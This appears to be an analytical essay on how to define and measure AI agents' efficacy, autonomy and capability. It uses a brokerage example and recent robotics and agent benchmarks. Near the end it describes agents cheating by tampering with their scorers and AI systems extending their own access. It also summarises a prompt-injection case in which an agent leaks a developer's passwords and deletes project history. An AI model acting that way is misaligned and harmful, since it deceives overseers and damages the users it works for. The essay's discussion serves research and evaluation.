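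Goal complexity looks robust in the first three rows only because the list contains no simple machine with large effects. One such machine is a controller that opens a dam's floodgates whenever the water passes a set height. It pursues one goal directly, so its goal complexity is 1, and it substantially changes a physical environment, so its efficacy is 4. Adding it as a fifth system lowers the correlation between efficacy and goal complexity from 0.94 to 0.12.

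Claude scores one level higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on efficacy, but it has both a stronger model and a set of tools, and the profiles don't separate their effects.

### How other frameworks divide the same facts

Feng and colleagues give the definition that most clearly separates autonomy from the other properties. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and grade it by the role left to the user.

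| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Example, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and directs | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks the user for preferences and expertise | Gemini Deep Research |
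| L4 | Approver | Contacts the user only when stuck or before consequential actions | Devin |
| L5 | Observer | Does everything while the user can only read logs or switch it off | The AI Scientist |

This definition includes neither the model's skill nor the agent's tools. A very capable agent can be at L1 if it has to wait for instructions, and a weak one can run on its own on simple, well-defined tasks. Stakes matter slightly at L4, because someone has to decide which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

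Feng and colleagues define autonomy independently of capability, but the method they propose for measuring it, assisted evaluation, depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help from a user. If the agent passes a chosen success threshold, it is rated L5. If it fails, the evaluator repeats the test with approvals, then with consultation, and so on until the agent passes, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. A stronger model needs less help, so two agents with the same approval settings could get different levels because one has a better model. A study that used this measurement could therefore find autonomy rising with capability even if developers' design choices did not contribute to the rise.

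Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, instead treat impact as part of autonomy, alongside oversight. Impact covers the actions an agent can take, from conversation only to running arbitrary code, and the environment it runs in, from one with restricted internet access and memory to one open to both the internet and the local machine. Oversight covers how the agents in a system hand work to one another, how often they consult a human, and what a human can see of their activity. Under this definition, impact can't be independent of autonomy as a whole, but one can still ask whether it varies with oversight.

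Cihon and colleagues scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, by reading their code. Their scores allow a rough check of whether applications with more impact consult humans less often. If lower, middle and higher count as 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between the sum of the two impact scores and how seldom the application consults a human is 0.36. Without GraphRAG, which scored low on almost everything, it is −0.25. The individual cases are more useful than the coefficient. GPT-Academic has the highest impact scores and always consults its user, while AutoTx has middling impact scores and never does.

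This sample is also small and selected, and its impact scores are not very reliable. Cihon and colleagues measured agreement among their three raters with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters reached 0.65 on human involvement but only 0.30 on available actions, in part because developers can add their own tools or other frameworks, which complicates the review. Even a definition restricted to access is therefore hard to apply consistently.

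*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* uses the word "capability" for much of what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify as efficacy. Its Agentic Risk and Capability framework lists running code, making payments and managing files as capabilities, along with cognitive ones such as planning. Some definitions also refer to human oversight, so "official communication" counts as a capability only if the system can publish on an organisation's behalf without it.

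*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) separates the properties most sharply, by tying each to a different part of the agent. Tools define the action space, configuration sets autonomy, and the model and its memory determine goal complexity.

The disagreement is easiest to see if we make three changes to the brokerage's assistant, one at a time, and compare how each framework would measure them.

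| Framework | The firm adds order entry | The client must approve each order | The developer installs a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Efficacy rises | Autonomy falls, and efficacy may fall | Goal complexity may rise, and efficacy may rise if access is very wide |
| Dung | Efficacy rises | Efficacy falls | Planning may improve |
| Feng and colleagues | Agency rises | Autonomy falls | Autonomy stays the same by definition but may rise when measured |
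| Cihon and colleagues | Autonomy rises, through impact | Autonomy falls, through oversight | No scored attribute changes |
| *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* | Capability rises | Placing trades may no longer count as a capability | Cognitive capabilities may rise |
| Stein | The action space grows | Autonomy falls | Goal complexity may rise |

Adding the order-entry tool changes five differently named properties across the six frameworks. A reader told that an agent's "capability" predicts its "autonomy" needs to know which framework defines each term, because some pairs of definitions partly describe the same list of tools.

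### What an access-only definition gives up

A researcher could remove these overlaps by defining efficacy as access alone, weighted by stakes. The score would depend on the agent's tools, the limits on them and the importance of what they reach. It would not depend on the model or on human approval, so it would be independent of capability and autonomy by definition. Cihon and colleagues' impact score comes close to this, because they don't run the agent and so don't observe how well its model performs.

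An efficacy score based only on an agent's tools and permissions does not measure its impact. A trading assistant whose orders the exchange always rejects would get the same score as one that trades competently with the same tool and account limit.

Empowerment, the measure that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest for an agent's control over its environment, makes the choice precise. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005. For an agent in state s, it is

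empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the agent's action, S′ is what it senses afterwards, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum runs over every possible way of choosing actions. If the assistant can place four different orders, each of which leaves the account in a distinguishable state, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The maximum removes the actual model from the calculation. A brilliant trader and a broken one with the same four orders both get 2 bits, so empowerment in this form describes access.

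Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose cut-offs for efficacy on a scale from 0 to 1, where agents that only observe score 0, intermediate impact starts at 0.33 and comprehensive impact starts at 0.67. Efficacy measured in bits can exceed 1, so someone has to choose a maximum to divide by, and that choice can change an agent's rating. On an empty Go board, for example, a player can place a stone on any of 361 points, which gives about 8.5 bits. If the maximum is the most that any player could have on that turn, AlphaGo scores 1 and its impact is comprehensive, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated it constrained.

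*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a version of empowerment that depends on the language model. It replaces what the agent senses with the underlying state of the environment, drops the maximum, and averages the mutual information over the states that the agent reaches by its own choices, which depend on the model and its prompt. An assistant that always sends the same order now scores 0 despite having full access. The paper offers this "effective empowerment" as a proxy for agentic capability, which an efficacy axis was supposed to be separate from. It still doesn't measure good judgment, because an assistant that chose among the four orders at random would score the full 2 bits on a single step.

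A supervisor using effective empowerment, unlike one using the version with the maximum, would have to rerun the agent every time the developer replaced its model.

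## The argument that capability turns access into impact

Empowerment depends only on access in one version and partly on the model in the other, and neither version takes account of stakes. A formula that combines access, skill and stakes shows which parts of the objection from capability are arithmetic and which depend on how deployers behave. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real agents:

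expected impact = Σ s(o) × p(o) × (1 − v(o)), summed over every outcome o in R

R is the set of outcomes an agent's access puts within reach. For each outcome o in R, s(o) is its stakes, p(o) is the probability that the agent would bring it about if nobody interfered, and v(o) is the probability that a human reviewer stops it. Stakes measure the size of an effect, whether good or bad.

### Where each property enters

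Access determines R. Before the brokerage switched on order entry, R contained only the effects of advice. Afterward it also contained trades in the client's account. R also includes things the agent has permission to do but has never done. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) warns that an attack can activate dormant permissions and unused tools, so a list of what an agent did last month may understate its reach.

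The stakes depend on what the agent works on. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a system that transliterates archived documents for a military with one that the military uses for targeting. Both are deployed in a military environment, but only the second deployment is high-stakes.

Capability sets the probabilities p(o). Generality is the number of kinds of outcome for which p(o) is well above zero. If the brokerage connected tax software and a mortgage portal to its assistant, R would gain two kinds of outcome, but a model good only at trading would rarely complete a tax return or a mortgage application. Goal complexity matters for outcomes that take many steps, where p(o) is hardest to keep high.

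The term v(o) accounts for human review. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for scoring the risks agents take, rates the harm intensity of an action separately from its scale, and rates oversight by how a person can intervene. It counts an agent with root access (full control of a computer) as under full oversight if a person has to confirm its actions. An agent can therefore have a very large R and a small expected impact.

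Other researchers have proposed similar formulas. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* borrows from the way banks estimate credit losses, and multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are more cautious. They write that for agents that act on their own, "capability + autonomy + access" leads to a potential for consequential external action. The plus signs mean that the properties combine in a way the paper does not specify. They object to multiplying everything together because a single zero would make the whole score zero, even though a failure can occur without, for example, any sophisticated strategy. Summing over outcomes avoids most of this problem, because if an agent can't place orders, the trades drop out of the sum but the effects of its advice remain.

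### One order and fifty orders

Suppose one model gets each step of a task right with probability 0.90 and another with probability 0.99. If the task has n steps and every step has to be right, each model's chance of success is its per-step probability raised to the power n.

| Steps | Success at 0.90 | Success at 0.99 | At least one error at 0.90 | At least one error at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
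| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 0.651 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.605 | 0.995 | 0.395 |
| 200 | below 0.001 | 0.134 | above 0.999 | 0.866 |

Now give both models the same order-entry tool and no human review. The client wants one order for $10,000 of shares, and also a plan of fifty linked orders that will rearrange a portfolio worth $1 million. Counting the plan only if it succeeds, the expected impact is:

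| | Model at 0.90 | Model at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Single order | $9,000 | $9,900 |
| Fifty-order plan | $5,154 | $605,006 |
| Both | $14,154 | $614,906 |

The better model has 10% more impact through the single order and 117 times as much through the plan. This is the objector's strongest example. Both models have identical access, and their results would differ modestly on a test of placing one order.

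Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same rule and turn it round to find the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate:

longest task ≈ ln(success rate) / ln(per-step reliability)

For a success rate of one half, this gives about 7 steps at a reliability of 0.90 and 69 steps at 0.99. Reducing the error rate tenfold therefore makes the task a model can complete half the time about ten times as long, whatever the model's starting reliability. In their tests of long sums, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If these are the lengths at which each model succeeded half the time, the formula implies per-step reliabilities of about 0.9997 and 0.9984. GPT-5 could then work about five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet, although a one-step exam would hardly distinguish them.

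### When some steps are riskier than others

The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only to simplify the algebra, and their experiments contradict the first. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Models that answered without reasoning first became less accurate as the task went on. When the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier answers, it made more errors later, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes.

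Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four families of synthetic task. A constant per-step reliability best fit the results in 28 of the 36 pairings of model and task family. In the family closest to real agent work, the model had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the target was two links away, and none succeeded more than a third of the time at sixteen. Mittal also found that accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the results are weak evidence of how far current agents can get.

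The result of the fifty-order example depends heavily on how the risk of failure changes during a task. Survival analysts call the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent's hazard is constant, so its success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. He abandoned that view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, which implies a falling hazard.

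If each step takes the same amount of human time, the same first-step reliabilities lead to very different chances of completing fifty steps:

| Hazard during the task | First step at 0.90 | First step at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Constant (k = 1) | 0.005 | 0.605 |
| Rises (k = 1.2) | 0.00001 | 0.33 |

If the hazard falls, the better model is less than three times as likely to finish as the weaker one, rather than 117 times as likely. Capability still helps in every row, but an objector who quotes the 117 figure is relying on the middle row.

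Nobody yet knows which row is closest to the truth. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) shows that the curves Ord relied on cannot tell us, because they come from many different tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a reliability of 0.999 at every step, and half are hard, with a reliability of 0.90 at every step. Average reliability across all tasks is about 0.95 on the first step. By the fifty-first step nearly all the hard tasks have failed, and average reliability on the remaining tasks is above 0.998. The hazard, or chance of failure at each step, therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within every task.

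Mixing tasks also explains an odd result in Mittal's paper. The mean per-step reliability is 0.61. If every step had that reliability, an agent would finish about 2% of eight-step tasks, but the paper projects 42%. The projection probably averages separate curves for different models and tasks, some of which hardly decline as tasks get longer, so average reliability is a poor guide to how often an agent will finish a long task.

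Zhao's remedy is to run the same agent on the same task several times and measure how often two runs both succeed. In one release of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, this method gives evidence against a constant or falling hazard for five frontier models. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained its estimates of human working time. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one that simply continues.

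### Better models and accidents

The last two columns of the first table support the other side. Over fifty steps, the probability of at least one error is 0.995 for the model at 0.90 and 0.395 for the model at 0.99. The expected number of errors falls from 5 to 0.5. If each wrong order costs the client $1,000, the better model reduces the expected loss from $5,000 to $500 with the same access.

So capability raises the impact that an agent's user wants and lowers some of the impact that nobody wants. The net effect depends on how much impact a failed task has. The calculation for the fifty-order plan gave a failed plan no impact, which favors the objector, because a botched plan also moves money. Suppose it moves $500,000 on average before someone stops it. The expected impact of the plan is then about $503,000 with the weaker model and $803,000 with the stronger one, a 1.6-fold difference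 instead of a 117-fold one. If a botched plan moved the full $1 million, capability would affect only whether the impact was what the client wanted, not its size.

The objection is therefore strongest where a failed action has no effect, as when an exchange rejects a malformed order. It is weakest where almost any action has large effects, since an agent that has permission to delete a company's database, for example, needs little skill to do so.

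*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* calculates the probability of at least one harmful action as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step and T is the number of steps before someone reviews the work. The paper describes this probability as growing faster than linearly with T, but the formula gives slower than linear growth. At h = 0.01, doubling T from 50 to 100 raises the probability only from 0.395 to 0.634.

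The hazard h does not equal one minus the agent's reliability, because many errors are harmless and a skilled agent can do harm by carrying out a criminal's instructions without error. Better skill lowers h for accidents but can raise the damage from misuse. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that an added capability may improve error detection in one deployment and support harmful use in another. Stix and colleagues expect occasional malfunctions to continue even if researchers learned how to give AI systems the right goals.

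The reduction in accidents also disappears if deployers respond by setting longer tasks. At a reliability of 0.99 per step, a task of about 524 steps has the same 0.995 chance of at least one error as a fifty-step task at 0.90. A firm that replaced its model and then gave the new one about ten times as much to do before each review would therefore have about the same chance of an error between reviews as before.

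### What a model can do and what it can reach

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, defines three terms that help show where the disagreement lies. A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do given any hypothetical access. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it can do now, with the access it has. Its *reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with any further access it could obtain from its present situation.

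A trained chatbot that is saved on a disk and not running has the absolute capability to chat but not the contextual capability. A system that can't reliably add six-digit numbers but can browse the web has six-digit addition as a reachable capability, because it could find an online calculator. Adding access expands a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged.

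In the formula, R would be built from the agent's contextual capabilities if its access were fixed, and from its reachable capabilities if it could extend that access. Model capability, meaning performance with suitable tools, is close to absolute capability. The objection from capability is therefore that absolute capabilities predict contextual and reachable ones in practice. Three mechanisms could produce this relationship.

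The simplest argument is that better models get more out of the same access, as the fifty-order plan illustrates. Sharkey and colleagues give another example. When they wrote, systems were too unreliable to make full use of scaffolding, but they expected slightly more capable systems to use it well and so be able to do much more. Using the same access better raises impact, but it does not make access itself correlate with capability.

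Deployers' decisions can turn a modest difference in capability into an all-or-nothing difference in access. Suppose a correct order earns a brokerage $100 and a wrong one costs it $1,000. Delegating orders loses an average of $10 per order at a reliability of 0.90 and gains $89 at 0.99. The firm would therefore grant order entry to the stronger model and refuse it to the weaker one, as it would to any agent below the break-even reliability of about 0.91. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic incentives to use more advanced systems for complex, high-stakes work and to give them broader affordances and permissions.

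The same reasoning can leave strong and weak models with equal access. If a wrong order costs $10,000, the firm loses $1 on an average order even with the model at 0.99, so neither model gets the tool. Deployers' caution produces a correlation between capability and access only if the break-even point falls between the models they are choosing from. In the most dangerous uses, it may be higher than any of those models can reach.

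A capable system might also gain access that nobody decided to give it. Sharkey and colleagues argue that very capable systems are more attractive to thieves and might be better able to extend their own access, so absolute capabilities and affordances "may become positively correlated" at high levels. A caption in the same paper calls the two "orthogonal". This is compatible with the warning because the caption means that deployers can change a system's access without changing its absolute capabilities, and the warning concerns what may happen if they lose that control.

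This mechanism would weaken the case for a separate efficacy axis more than the other two mechanisms would, because R itself would depend on the model. A list of an agent's tools would cover only its contextual capabilities, though that is enough for agents that can't extend their access.

### What access controls whatever the model

A system in cold storage has no expected impact, because R is empty and the sum is zero whatever the probabilities. This is the clearest reply to the objection, though few deployed agents are in that position. An agent without tools cannot act directly, but its advice can still have influence.

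A more useful reply considers partial limits on access. Since no probability can exceed 1, an agent's expected impact cannot exceed the total stakes of the outcomes in R. If the brokerage limits its assistant to $10,000 of trades in total, no model can move more than $10,000 through the account. The better model's expected impact is then $9,900 instead of $614,906, and replacing it with a perfect one would add only $100. With a low enough limit, a supervisor can bound an agent's direct impact without testing the model.

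The limit has to cover the total of an agent's orders. Stein notes that AI agents can carry out new trading strategies faster and more cheaply than humans, so a cap of $10,000 on each order would not stop an agent from placing a hundred of them. A ceiling is also a poor estimate of impact where access is wide. With access to the full account, the ceiling is $1,010,000 for either model, about 70 times the expected impact of the weaker one. A supervisor who rated agents only by their ceilings would treat the two models alike.

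*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why someone might want to limit access even for a good model. It imagines a developer who asks an agent to summarise the problems that users have reported with a piece of software. One report contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, sending the developer's passwords to a stranger and deleting the project's history. Each step looks like an ordinary action because the agent runs with all of the developer's privileges. If the agent had not had permission to send data to unknown addresses, it could not have leaked the passwords, even if it had followed the instructions. Chen and colleagues compare an agent to a partially trusted human delegate, whose authority an employer would limit in advance.

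Human review is another separate factor, and its effect also depends on the length of the task. Suppose the client reviews each of the fifty orders and catches half of the mistakes, which the agent then corrects. The weaker model's reliability rises from 0.90 to 0.95 per step, and its chance of completing the plan rises from 0.005 to 0.077. But if the client wrongly blocks one good order in a hundred, and a blocked order ends the plan, the stronger model's chance of completing it falls from 0.605 to 0.366. Reducing an agent's autonomy can therefore raise or lower its impact, even though the reviewer can only block actions.

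Access and capability are not the same property just because they interact. A worker's pay is the hourly rate times the hours worked, so the value of a raise depends on how many hours the worker gets, and it is zero for someone with no shifts. The rate and the hours are still separate quantities, and an employer needs to know both to predict the wage bill.

### When access and capability add up on a log scale

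Pay suggests a tidy way to separate the axes, because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log(pay) = log(rate) + log(hours)

Efficacy would separate in the same way if every probability in the formula split into two factors, p(o) = q × a(o), where q depends only on the model and a(o) only on the agent's access and the outcome. With human review held fixed and absorbed into a(o), q moves outside the sum:

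expected impact = q × Σ s(o) × a(o)

log(expected impact) = log q + log(Σ s(o) × a(o))

A supervisor could then score access and capability separately and add the scores, provided the brokerage allows only single orders. In that case, raising the account limit from $10,000 to $1 million multiplies the expected impact by 100 for both models, from $9,000 to $900,000 and from $9,900 to $990,000. This method doesn't work for an agent with no access, because zero has no logarithm.

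The split fails when outcomes take different numbers of steps. Adding the fifty-order plan to the single order multiplies the weaker model's expected impact by 1.6 and the stronger model's by 62. No single factor q describes the stronger model's advantage, because the ratio between the two models is 1.1 for one order and 117 for fifty.

It also fails when a tool makes up for a model's weakness. Suppose a bookkeeping task needs fifty correct sums. One model gets each sum right with probability 0.90 and another with probability 0.99, and a calculator brings both to 0.99. The calculator raises the weaker model's chance of finishing from 0.005 to 0.605 and does nothing for the stronger one. Extra access narrows the gap between the models here, but widened it in the trading example. An auditor adding up separate scores would first need to know whether a new tool gives an agent longer tasks to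 attempt or makes the existing steps easier.

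## Experiments that vary the model or its access

A researcher could test whether a new tool lengthens the tasks an agent attempts or makes its existing steps easier. The design is a grid with a model in each row and a level of access in each column, and every model attempts the same tasks at every level. For the brokerage, the columns might be a chat window, order entry with a $10,000 limit, order entry with a $1 million limit, and full control of the account. The rows might be five models that range from poor to excellent on a test of trading judgment.

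The prompts, the memory and the amount of human review have to stay the same in every cell. The agents would trade in a simulated market. The researcher would log every change to the account, including changes that nobody asked for, and weight each one by the money at stake. A row then gives the effect of access on one model, and a column gives the effect of capability at one level of access. Four cells are enough to measure how the two interact:

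interaction = (strong model, wide access − strong model, narrow access) − (weak model, wide access − weak model, narrow access)

In the invented example of one order and fifty, adding the fifty-order plan raised expected impact by $599,852 more for the stronger model than for the weaker one, and that difference is the interaction.

No published study appears to cover a full grid like this, with several models, several levels of permission and outcomes weighted by stakes, but researchers have filled in parts of it.

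### One model, several connections

Anthropic connected the same model to the same robot in several ways and found that success depended heavily on the control method. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the robot's joints themselves, but they completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller (a separate program already trained to move the robot) or used simple orientation tools.

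A model that sets every joint has wider access than one that uses the controller, because it can in principle make any movement the controller can make. The models achieved less with joint control, so a supervisor who ranked the efficacy of these deployments by the size of the action space would have put them in the wrong order.

Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, found the opposite with a two-armed robot. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to pick from a menu of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded in 25% of attempts on the simpler of two tests. When it worked from camera images and directed the movements itself, it reached 90% on the harder test. The gap probably understates the difference, because the model used the menu on the easier test. Conventional robot software (a classical control stack) succeeded in 30% of attempts on the harder test.

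Narrow tools don't consistently help or hurt, so an evaluator has to find out by trial which tools suit a model. Someone who had tested Astra only with the menu would have concluded that it could barely control a robot.

Smaller changes to the connection matter too. RoboColiseum is a simulated test platform for robots, and its team removed parts of a working agent one at a time, according to 新智元's Chinese-language report *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the agent's success at following instructions fell only from 90% to 80%, but its average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6 and its average time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. An agent that needs twice as many decisions to move real objects has more chances to knock something over, which a success rate doesn't measure.

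When the agent's record of its past actions was removed, it put a block in a box in only two of four layouts, down from all four. In both failures it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same attempt to place it. The models also recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until a line of advice told them to hold the handles, after which they lifted it properly. A deployer could add that line in a minute without changing the model or its permissions.

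### Several models, one body

Another experiment kept access fixed and varied the model. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several language models the same simulated humanoid, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. On each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

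| Model | Successes in 100 episodes | Score out of 100, with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 41 | 53.7 |

If the episodes are independent, the 18-point gap in successes between Astra and Fable has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is probably real. The 2-point gap between Fable and Sol could easily be due to chance.

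An efficacy score based only on access would rate all three models the same, but the difference between their results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Better models had more effect only on tasks of medium difficulty for current models, such as fitting a part onto a moving cart, where Astra had a perfect score.

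Results like these go out of date quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests models on a real two-armed robot with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 19.6% of these attempts and that GPT-6.2 Astra, using the same robot two months later, completed 41.2%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, a task at which every earlier model had failed in 143 valid attempts.

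For agents that work on computers, the best measure of how fast capability grows is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

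A task length that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. If a brokerage always installed the latest model and reviewed its assistant's permissions every January, the assistant could attempt tasks about ten times as long at each review as at the last, using the same order-entry tool.

That supports the objection from capability, but time horizons measure capability and leave out impact. A 27-hour task counts the same whether the code runs a hobby website or a payment system. Time horizons also don't measure how long people let agents run. The growth may not carry over to work that is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful, and that the models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

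Easy tests also make it hard to measure an interaction between model and tools. When two models both succeed at nearly every task, extra tools can't improve either score by much, so the interaction looks like zero whatever its true size. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its updated suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete.

### Whether generality widens the environments an agent can affect

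A language model that can control a humanoid robot, play a toy piano and write software is arguably more general than most earlier systems. A more general model can act in more kinds of environment, but this does not necessarily mean that generality raises efficacy.

Playground combined several robot benchmarks into an index in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) and found that language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system with an architecture designed for robots. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, and then to 43% in the next three months. A firm that wants an agent to act on physical objects can increasingly connect a general model it already uses to a robot.

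The gains are uneven, however. In the RoboColiseum tests, language models beat a specialised robot program at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed it at general manipulation, which includes opening doors and pouring. Another new benchmark, Robots' Last Exam, uses real workplaces, with jobs such as making milk tea and running a till. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero there on manipulation.

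Generality therefore increases the range of environments in which a model could have an effect, but someone still has to connect the model to the hardware. Connecting Astra to a robot arm moves that deployment from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's mediated column to their physical one, but doesn't change the classification of the same model in a chat window. Generality also isn't necessary for physical effects, as their scores for the Waymo car show. Generality and efficacy will probably be correlated across deployed agents, because once a general model can operate a new machine without special training, connecting it becomes cheap and more firms will do so.

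### Grids of models and scaffolds

Some researchers have varied both the model and its surroundings, usually its scaffold. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models with several scaffolds on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs. They found that higher reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model work longer before it answers, lowered accuracy in the majority of runs. The results for a given model therefore depend on how it is configured.

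Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a larger version of this data set, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, together with a second collection of benchmarks. They treat the log-odds that an agent solves a task as a sum:

log-odds = average + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold)

The last term, the interaction, is large if some models do unusually well with particular scaffolds. A scaffold that helps every model equally contributes only to the "scaffold" term and doesn't change the ranking of models.

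To see how much the interaction matters, Hardy and colleagues estimate how closely two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. With a very large number of tasks, their measure simplifies to

agreement between scaffolds = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × scaffold))

where V is the variance of each term. Their estimates range from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another. If every benchmark had enough tasks for the simple formula to hold, 0.852 would mean that the interaction varies about a sixth as much as the models do, and 0.151 would mean that it varies 5.6 times as much. Real benchmarks have limited numbers of tasks, so noise accounts for some of the disagreement.

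A regulator who hopes that a good test of the model will be enough has a problem, because benchmarks rank models less reliably than they rank complete agents. Hardy and colleagues find that rankings of agents, each a fixed pairing of model and scaffold, have a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, where 1 is perfect. For rankings of the underlying models, the reliability is between 0.148 and 0.841. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having tried too few scaffolds. Changing the scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. For example, two versions of an agent could have equal scores when one completes payments and the other completes summaries, although the stakes of those tasks are very different.

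Hardy and colleagues list enough models and scaffolds across the nine benchmarks for 438 pairings, but the data contain only 287 (66%). On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, 13 models account for 14 pairings, so only one model ran with both scaffolds. Any estimate of the interaction between model and scaffold on that benchmark alone depends almost entirely on that one model.

### An interaction worked out from real scores

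RoboColiseum reports enough data to calculate one interaction. It tested four models in the same control framework, then degraded the camera images with noise and obstructions. This changes what the deployment lets the agent perceive, which is part of efficacy, although it doesn't change the agent's permissions. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell by 0.20 points, Gemini 4 Argon's by 0.26, GPT-6 Astra's by 0.32 and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 0.77. Let c and s be the scores of Claude and Sol with clear images.

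| | Clear images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | c | c − 0.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | s | s − 0.77 |

Clear images are the wider access. Going from degraded to clear images adds 0.20 for Claude and 0.77 for Sol:

effect of clear images on Claude = c − (c − 0.20) = 0.20

effect of clear images on Sol = s − (s − 0.77) = 0.77

interaction = 0.20 − 0.77 = −0.57

The starting scores cancel out. The sign is negative because good images helped Claude, which had the higher overall score, less than they helped Sol. The calculator in the bookkeeping example follows the same pattern, with better access making up for a weaker model.

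An interaction can disappear when the scale changes, as it did in the asbestos figures. The two models would have lost the same proportion of their scores only if Sol's score with clear images was 3.85 times Claude's (0.77 / 0.20). That is very unlikely because Claude came first overall, so the interaction almost certainly holds on a ratio scale too.

Its size depends on which models we compare. Between Claude and Gemini it is −0.06, about a tenth as large. Gemini came last overall but lost less than Astra, which came second, so a model's general score did not reliably predict how much it depended on a clear view.

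### What a model chooses to do

Two models with equal skill and access can still behave differently. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them or crossing a boundary they should respect. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. Faisal (2026) reports the full range of results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

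| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
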